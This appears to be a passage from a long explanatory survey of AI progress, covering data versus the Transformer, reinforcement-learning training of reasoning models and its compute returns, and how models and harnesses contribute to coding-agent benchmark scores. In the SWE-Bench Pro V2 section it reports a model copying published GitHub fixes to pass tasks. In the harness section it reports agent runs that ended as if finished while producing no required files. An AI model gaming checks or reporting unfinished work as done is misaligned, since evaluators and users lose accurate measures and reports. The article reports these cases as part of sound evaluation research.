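The finding that data mattered more than recipes is compatible with the finding that the Transformer mattered most. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the crossed experiment left out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, which left out nearly everything attributed to data in the crossed experiment. The two studies also used different measures, and text chosen for its resemblance to exam questions can greatly raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss on Wikipedia.

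The accounts by Ho and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues conflict, because both try to explain the fall in loss over roughly the same years. Their totals differ by a factor of 6.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either. They disagree more seriously about where the gains came from. Ho and colleagues describe a steady series of improvements that would have helped at any scale, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to two large changes whose benefit increased as budgets grew. Small-scale experiments favour the second account, since the many minor improvements add up to very little at that scale, but nobody has published a comparison of large LSTMs with large Transformers.

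The size of the data effect in the largest models is also unresolved. Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but scores much higher on MMLU. The comparison implies that methods and data together reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, at a scale thousands of times larger than the crossed experiment. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because OpenAI changed both the network and the training text.

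## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning and longer thinking

OpenAI also gave gpt-oss-20b a stage of training that GPT-3 never had. After pretraining, the model practised on problems whose answers a program could check, and it learned to write out its working before answering. Developers call this working a chain of thought, and they call models trained this way reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

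A reasoning model can beat its predecessor because training has made it better at solving problems, or because it uses many more tokens on each problem. The extra tokens cost money every time the model is used, as search does in board games, so how far progress can continue at an affordable price depends on which of the two contributes more to the improvement.

### Training with an automatic check

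Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems that a program can mark, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with tests. The method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model R1 repeats four steps:

1. Have the current model write a group of G answers to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Check each answer automatically. In the simplest version, the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
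3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group.
4. Change the weights so that the tokens of better-than-average answers become more probable and those of worse-than-average answers less probable.

The comparison in step 3 is the group-relative advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only +0.58, so training reinforces right answers more strongly when they are rarer.

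Step 4 maximises the average, over all the tokens in the group, of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here ρ is the token's probability in the updated model divided by its probability in the model that wrote the answer, and the clip function holds ρ within a small distance ε of 1. This stops one lucky answer from changing the model too much in a single update. DeepSeek also subtracted a penalty for drifting far from a reference model. The method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gets the advantage by comparing the answers with one another, whereas an older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate it.

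Nobody marks the individual steps of the working, just as nobody told AlphaGo Zero which of its moves had won the game. But AlphaGo Zero could start from random play, because every game of Go has a winner. A language model has to get some answers right before it can learn anything, because if all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight contains a right answer less than 1% of the time.

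### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI announced o1, it reported the model's results on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the questions on average. With one try at each question, o1 solved 74%, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%. OpenAI did not publish the training method.

DeepSeek published a model and its training method in January 2025. Its engineers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. This produced R1-Zero, whose score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the engineers had not asked for longer ones. R1, which also learned from worked examples and went through several further stages of training,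 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 129.1 and o1 142.7, a gap of nearly 14 points. It gives DeepSeek-V3 133.1 and R1 139.7, a gap of 6.6 points. The smaller gap probably understates the effect of the training, because V3, as Epoch AI notes, had already learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

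### Better training or longer answers

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training, meaning how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. It fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. According to the curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. Other tests and pairs of models gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

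Epoch AI's researchers think this gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's. The comparison depends on scale, because the Transformer's advantage grew with compute in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

The same researchers then tried to divide the gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. They assumed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with extended thinking on or off, was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with extended thinking off measures the effect of training, and the further improvement from switching it on measures the effect of the extra tokens. Each contributed about half. But 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with extended thinking off, so some of the benefit of longer answers was counted as a benefit of training.

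Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), used the same data to compare the models at equal length. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used and found nearly straight lines. He used each line to estimate what 3.7 would score with only as many tokens as 3.5. The difference between that estimate and 3.5's score is the gain from training with the number of tokens held fixed, and the rest of 3.7's improvement comes from writing more.

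| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The answers that earned the best MATH scores were up to 30 times as long, and so cost up to 30 times as much. Ord points out that a straight line cannot continue to 100%, but when he fitted S-shaped curves instead, he found that longer answers still contributed more.

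These shares depend on the order in which training and tokens are added, as the credit for AlexNet's methods and chips did. Ord adds the tokens last, after training has taught the model to use them. If the untrained model could have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, adding training last would credit it with all 34 points on MATH. Averaging the two orders, which gives the Shapley shares, would then assign 20 points to training and 14 to tokens. Training's share is probably lower, because the untrained model could gain something by making many attempts. Most of the gain still requires both training and tokens. The data also come from a single pair of models whose relationship is a guess, though Ord observes that if 3.7 had a better base than 3.5, the true effect of reinforcement learning would be even smaller.

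Users of current models pay more for longer thinking. In one comparison by the programmer Simon Willison, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 5,311 output tokens at its "high" setting and 31,477 at "xhigh", which cost about six times as much.

### How much each kind of compute buys

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against run-time compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the logarithmic horizontal axes, but the spacing shows that each covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more run-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning.

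In a later analysis, Ord concluded from these slopes that reinforcement learning must be scaled up by about twice as many factors of ten as run-time compute to give the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% accuracy would then take 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much training. A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fits this estimate. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

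That was still worthwhile while reinforcement learning used little compute. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training compute by less than a tenth. It stops being worthwhile once the two stages use equal amounts, as a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested they did for its model Grok 4 in July 2025. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5.

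Ord estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, is worth a 1,000-fold increase in run-time compute, and therefore a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The 1,000-fold figure is uncertain. Ord cites Jones's experiments with Hex for it, but at the rate Jones found, a hundredfold increase in training replaces only a 225-fold increase in search. Squaring 225 instead of 1,000 gives about a 50,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which would still be more than a laboratory could manage if it already used half its training compute for reinforcement learning.

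*METR Time Horizons* notes that if longer thinking has been the main source of recent gains, progress should soon fall back to its pace before 2024. Progress had not slowed to that pace by September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166, a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in little more than a year. This counts against the idea that the affordable gains were nearly used up. It does not refute Ord's arithmetic, since the laboratories may have trained larger base models or found better methods in the meantime.

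*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that rising token counts need not mean that costs are growing out of proportion to the work done. A program that would take an engineer four hours needs more code, and so more tokens, than one that would take an hour. If a new model can complete the longer job, it costs more to run, but it also replaces more expensive human work. The paper therefore measures the cost of the tokens as a fraction of the cost of a person doing the same task. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 left this fraction roughly unchanged, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper's charts use invented data, so the argument remains a hypothesis. It also doesn't apply to Ord's table, where both versions of Claude answered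 the same questions and the newer one wrote more.

### Whether training creates ability

A straight line on a logarithmic chart does not show that a model is thinking well. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that brute force produces similar lines. When researchers let ordinary language models answer the same question repeatedly and count it as solved if any answer is right, the score climbs steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts. An ordinary model therefore seems able to solve many more problems than it usually does. Perhaps reinforcement learning only teaches it to produce its best answers more often.

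Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, then its chance of solving it within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Imagine a test with two problems, A and B:

| | Chance on A, per try | Chance on B, per try | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
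| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score on a single try, yet the untrained model solves more with 100 tries. It has a 2% chance of solving problem B on each try, so its chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning, on tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. After reinforcement learning, the models did better with one try per problem but worse with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight model scored about 9 points higher before reinforcement learning than after it when given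 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 very hard school mathematics questions solved by a model without reinforcement learning, 24 had at least one sound solution, as did five of six clear cases from the AIME. The same pattern appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are even less plausible because an answer must pass every test.

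They also measured the probability the untrained model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These solutions were typical of what the untrained model was already likely to write, though the comparison used only two problems. Sampling 32 answers to each problem in training instead of 8 helped the trained model slightly, as did making its output more random, but the untrained model still scored higher at large k. Six different reinforcement-learning algorithms gave nearly the same result, with gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the untrained model's pass@256.

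Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on R1's written solutions beat its own base model at every k. It had acquired something new from R1, a larger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had found something similar with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which reached 72.6% on the AIME after training on R1's solutions but only 47.0% after reinforcement learning of its own.

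The length of the training may matter too. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer runs could overtake the base model. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, compared with 832 for one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues had tested. They used about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code, and repeatedly reset the reference model that the penalty keeps the trained model close to. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many times it tried. On several mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, the result at large k stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

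The two sets of results are compatible. Pretraining and distillation had probably exposed these models to a great deal of competition mathematics, so reinforcement learning could do little except make good solutions more frequent. A model has more to learn from unfamiliar puzzles, but it gets no signal from problems it never solves. One remedy is a curriculum, in which training moves from easier problems to harder ones as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues that this can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

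Even if training only made existing ability more reliable, it could be very useful. A 2% chance of solving a problem is useful to somebody with the money for hundreds of attempts and an automatic checker, but without the checker nobody can tell which answer is right. The experiments also used fairly small open models and short training runs, and nobody outside the laboratories can repeat them on the systems that have since solved open problems in mathematics.

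### Predicting the return on training

Hoffmann and colleagues could predict the loss of a pretrained model before training it, but reinforcement learning had no comparable rule until late 2025. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted the share of problems solved, R, with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

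where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours with B = 1. It scores 45% at 10,000 hours, 57% at 100,000 and just under 60% at a million. The last tenfold increase buys less than 3 points.

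Their recommended combination of methods, ScaleRL, followed such a curve closely. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, the formula predicted the second half well. Many details of the method, such as how to average the error over tokens, changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling without changing the ceiling much. Some choices did raise it, including a larger base model and higher numerical precision in the network's last layer. A small trial can therefore mislead, because the method that is ahead early may have the lower ceiling.

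The formula predicts accuracy on unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems, so it can't show whether training creates new ability. A ceiling on accuracy for one collection also doesn't necessarily limit what the model might learn from harder or more varied ones.

### The break in Epoch's index

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Both figures are slopes of lines through record-setting models. The shallower line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the steeper one begins with o1-mini.

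The difference of 8 points a year may not be due to reinforcement learning alone, because several things changed together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions of later data. On three measures, a separate straight line for each type of model worked best, with reasoning models showing a sudden jump and then progressing two to three times as fast. According to the researchers, heavier reinforcement learning, greater run-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so their effects cannot be separated by dates alone. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on some measures. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the change in pace in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

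Comparing individual models gives better evidence that something other than pretraining was responsible. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute than o1, but GPT-4.5, which did not use reasoning, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 5 points below o1. GPT-5 then reached 150 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, on a smaller model.

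The faster progress may also cover a narrower range of skills than a single index suggests. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models to compare against. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not trained for.

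Results on other tests are mixed. Epoch AI compared pairs of models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning improved results on about nine-tenths of benchmarks. It barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken, but it did help on a test of open-ended idea generation. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice. If it doesn't, he says, models become extremely good at whatever people turn into a benchmark or a training exercise but still fall short on real work.

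### One speed-up at each company

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the index had hidden a difference between companies. The 2024 break in the trend appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. OpenAI sped up, overtook the others and set nearly all the records for a while, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025.

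Many people attribute the later break to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and so help Anthropic's staff build the next model. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated this at the company for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

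nostalgebraist suggests a simpler reading: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning gave each company one doubling of pace, and Anthropic's came later. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's break in 2024, because they were not yet good enough. And if agents had added a second speed-up to the first, one would expect the record scores to be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, which they are not.

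Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. The later rates here run to mid-September 2026.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2024 to December 2025) | 12.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra | about 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 10.9 | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | about 17 |

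OpenAI's engineers had coding agents too. Epoch AI found that very demanding contributions to the code of OpenAI's agent, Codex, became about four times as frequent between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Yet OpenAI's pace on the index hardly changed. This supports nostalgebraist's reading, but only weakly, because an error of 3 points in a single score would shift one of the later rates by about 4 points a year.

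Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months earlier. If reasoning training also caused the later break, it must have been because Anthropic used much more of it, not because it was new. This is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the break began. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

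### What the laboratories have not published

Testing nostalgebraist's explanation directly would require knowing how much reinforcement learning went into each Claude model, which Anthropic does not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers.

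DeepSeek is a rare exception. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, it reported that turning the V3 base into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours. Training V3 had taken about 2.8 million, so the reasoning stage added roughly 5%. That figure describes one model from the beginning of 2025, and the share may have grown enormously since. Without later figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a new model scores higher on Epoch's index because its developer used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning, found a better way to do it, used better practice problems or started from a stronger base.

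Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily do the analysis he had to piece together from public data. They could take one base model, give copies of it different amounts of reinforcement learning, and test each copy at several token budgets. Running each copy hundreds of times on every problem would also show whether the extra training added solutions that the base model never finds.

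## Coding agents: the model and the software around it

A reasoning model by itself only produces text. To repair a faulty program, it also needs a harness, which is software that lets it open files, change them and run tests. A coding agent is a model working inside a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. Companies sometimes release a new model and a major update to its harness together, so either could explain an improvement in the agent. But the two are separate pieces of software, so researchers can swap one and keep the other.

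### One bug fix, step by step

A language model retains no information between calls, so the harness runs a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, finds the command in the model's reply, carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. When the text grows too long for the model's input, many harnesses shorten or summarise it.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a programming task that makes a good example. An open-source security scanner has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it cannot read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder without the ending ".app". Suppose that it reports "Sample.app" where it should report "Sample". An agent might fix the fault like this:

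| Step | Learned or ordinary code |
|---|---|
| 1. Copy the project into a sealed container and send the model the bug report | Ordinary code |
| 2. Write a command to search for the place where the scanner reads names | Learned |
| 3. Run the search and return the matching lines | Ordinary code |
| 4. Work out which function is at fault and write a change to it | Learned |
| 5. Save the change in the file | Ordinary code |
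| 6. Write a small test and ask to run it | Learned |
| 7. Run the test, which fails, and return the error message | Ordinary code |
| 8. Read the error, correct the change and ask for another run | Learned |
| 9. Run the test again, which now passes | Ordinary code |
| 10. Decide that the work is finished | Learned |
| 11. Save the finished changes for grading | Ordinary code |

The model makes every decision about the bug, but the harness affects those decisions by controlling what information the model receives, which commands it can use and how long it can run. If the harness cut off the error message in step 7 too early, the model would have to guess what went wrong.

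Harnesses differ in how much they leave to the model. The simplest in common use, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, the command line. In Agentless, programmers fixed the order of work (find the fault, repair it, check the repair), and the model only fills in each stage. Other harnesses add memory, helper models or automatic checks. Some researchers class coding agents as neurosymbolic systems because they combine a model with hand-written code.

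### Changing one side at a time

For two years the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass tests it has not seen. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of harnesses, collects published scores for many pairings of model and harness.

With mini-SWE-agent as the harness, the score rose from 52.8% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model solved 120 more of the 500 problems with the same 100 lines of code around it. Keeping the model and changing the harness gives the following ranges, leaving out scores that developers reported with their own unpublished harnesses:

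| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent with tools) | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 |

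OpenHands is a much richer harness than mini-SWE-agent, with file editing and web browsing, yet with Opus 4.5 it solved only four more problems. These runs were not designed as one experiment, so they can only suggest that better models have made elaborate harnesses unnecessary. Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in its mini-SWE-agent run using extended thinking, with a medium amount of reasoning, so some of the 24-point gain came from run-time compute. The early version of SWE-agent, which gave the two oldest models their lowest scores, has no result for the newer ones, and that alone would probably have shrunk the ranges somewhat.

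Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in its own harness. Guo and colleagues attribute leads of this size (2 to 4 points) to better prompts, extra compute and choosing among several candidate fixes. Choosing among candidates is a form of search, so a gain from the harness can have more than one source.

SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the best agents. Dan and colleagues explain that leading systems were scoring near the maximum, and that it had become hard to rule out that the older problems were in the models' training data. Some of the test containers also held later versions of the project's code, including the fix. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it checked rejected correct solutions, and it stopped using the benchmark in 2026.

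### Where the harness matters more

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, such as installing software or repairing files. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its public leaderboard with results from at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness, and 76.4% in Meta-Harness.

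Four of the leaderboard scores show roughly how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness, the software around it. Terminus 2 is a general-purpose harness, and Codex CLI is the command-line version of OpenAI's own harness.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |

The strongest pairing of model and harness scores 27.7 points higher than the weakest. Switching to the better model adds 18.8 points if done first and 13.3 if done second. Switching to the better harness adds 14.4 points if done first and 8.9 if done second. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley shares of about 16 points for the model and 12 for the harness. These shares are approximate because the entries come from different submitters, who may have used different prompts and budgets.

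Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, arguing that when models are of similar ability and the task takes many steps, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice of model. They cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran models on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for programming, and 34% in a generalist one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell by nearly 48 points.

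Such gaps show how much an unsuitable harness can reduce performance. Developers would not normally release a coding agent with the worse of the two harnesses, so the gaps do not show that better harnesses explain much of the progress in these agents.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models with three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries and no error recovery. The improved harness selected relevant material for the model's input and retried failed commands. The full harness also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state.

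| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness (across a row) changes the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model (down a column) changes it by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues found that the variance in scores across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models.

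That ratio depends heavily on the choice of models. The researchers picked three because they ranked close together on a coding leaderboard, while the harnesses ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate. Adding GPT-4o would have greatly increased the variance between models. The harnesses may also have been weak. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% on this experiment's 100 problems in the full harness, whereas Guo and colleagues report that it scores 78.2% on the whole benchmark in mini-SWE-agent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the 100 problems may have been harder than average and each run was limited to 50 steps. Still, some of the gains in this experiment may come from removing handicaps that a well-designed simple harness never had.

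### SWE-Bench Pro V2

SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, uses longer tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Dan and colleagues released a corrected version in October 2026, after repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. One of these was the Mac scanner task, whose hidden test expected "Sample". The original instructions didn't include the requirement to remove ".app", and no agent passed. All five systems in the comparison passed once the instructions included it.

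Agents could also pass without solving the problem. With internet access, one leading model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub for 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. When the researchers blocked the site, it still passed only 237 of them. The new version lets an agent contact only its own model while it works, and the main results come from testing the agent's changes on a clean copy of the project.

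To compare the effect of the model with that of the harness, Dan and colleagues ran three models with downloadable weights on all 642 remaining tasks in three harnesses. Two of the harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, have special tools for reading, searching and editing files, which the third, mini-SWE-agent, lacks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
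| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Each of the 5,778 runs either solved its task or did not. The task explained 31.7% of the variation in these outcomes, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3%, and the particular pairing of model and harness another 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task.

The model's 2.7% may look like evidence that models hardly matter, but it mostly reflects which models were in the test. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the model's share is roughly

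variance of the models' average scores / p(1 − p)

where p is the overall success rate. The three models average 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, and p is about 0.94, which gives 0.0015/0.057, or 2.6%. If a model that solved 40% of the tasks took Inkling's place, the same calculation would give about 41%. The harness's share is small for a similar reason, since all three harnesses are current and work well.

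The same caution applies to comparing this experiment with Zhang and colleagues' grid. By their formula, the variance between models in the table above is about 4.6 times the variance between harnesses, the reverse of their finding. Without Inkling, the two variances are nearly equal. Each experiment measures the effect of choosing among three particular models and three particular harnesses, not how important models or harnesses are in general.

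The harness affected cost more than success rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but solved nearly the same share of tasks in both. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. A company choosing a harness for one of these models would therefore have more reason to compare costs than success rates.

### Whether harness gains shrink as models improve

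The falling ranges on SWE-bench Verified suggest that a better model needs less help from its harness. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) found further support in 53 tasks taken from software that runs language models for users, with each task run three times. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. In their developers' harnesses, Opus 5 solved 69.8% (Claude Code) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% (Codex). The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3 of 159 attempts and could easily be chance, but neither model showed any sign of gaining from its developer's harness.

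A stronger test would include models too weak to do the tasks without help. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five harnesses with four small models that fit on one consumer graphics card. The 18 tasks required finished files, such as a data-cleaning script or a report, and a program scored each result from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang built one of the harnesses, Mingbird, for small models.

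| Weights in the model | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

The smallest model running in Mingbird slightly outscored a model six times its size running in OpenCode. That comparison is fragile, because two repeats of the Mingbird runs gave only 0.50 and 0.43. Even those scores are far above the smallest model's scores in any other harness.

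Much of the advantage came from producing the required files at all. Of 357 usable runs across the five harnesses, 127 left none of them, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the work were done. Mingbird checks the files before it accepts that a task is finished. Switching off all six checks made no clear difference to the average score at any model size, although Wang and Huang had expected the checks to be Mingbird's main strength. Removing a single rule that stops the model repeating the same action lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41.

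The table gives mixed evidence on whether the choice of harness matters less as models get larger. Mingbird's lead over its best rival falls from 0.48 with the smallest model to 0.08 with the largest, but the gap between the best and worst harness grows from 0.65 to 0.82. Wang and Huang conclude that four models are too few to settle the question. Small models cannot follow the reply format that mini-SWE-agent requires, so its scores stay near zero while the others rise. With the largest model, Mingbird and goose both get perfect scores on eight tasks, which hides any further advantage. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also comes from a different family, so it may not fit the same trend as the others.

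Earlier studies that Wang and Huang review also have conflicting results. In a comparison of five models on a test of general assistance, the most capable model gained the most from a better harness on the harder questions. In another comparison, of ten models, more capable models gained less from a better harness when fixing a reported bug, but more when doing open-ended work on a whole project.

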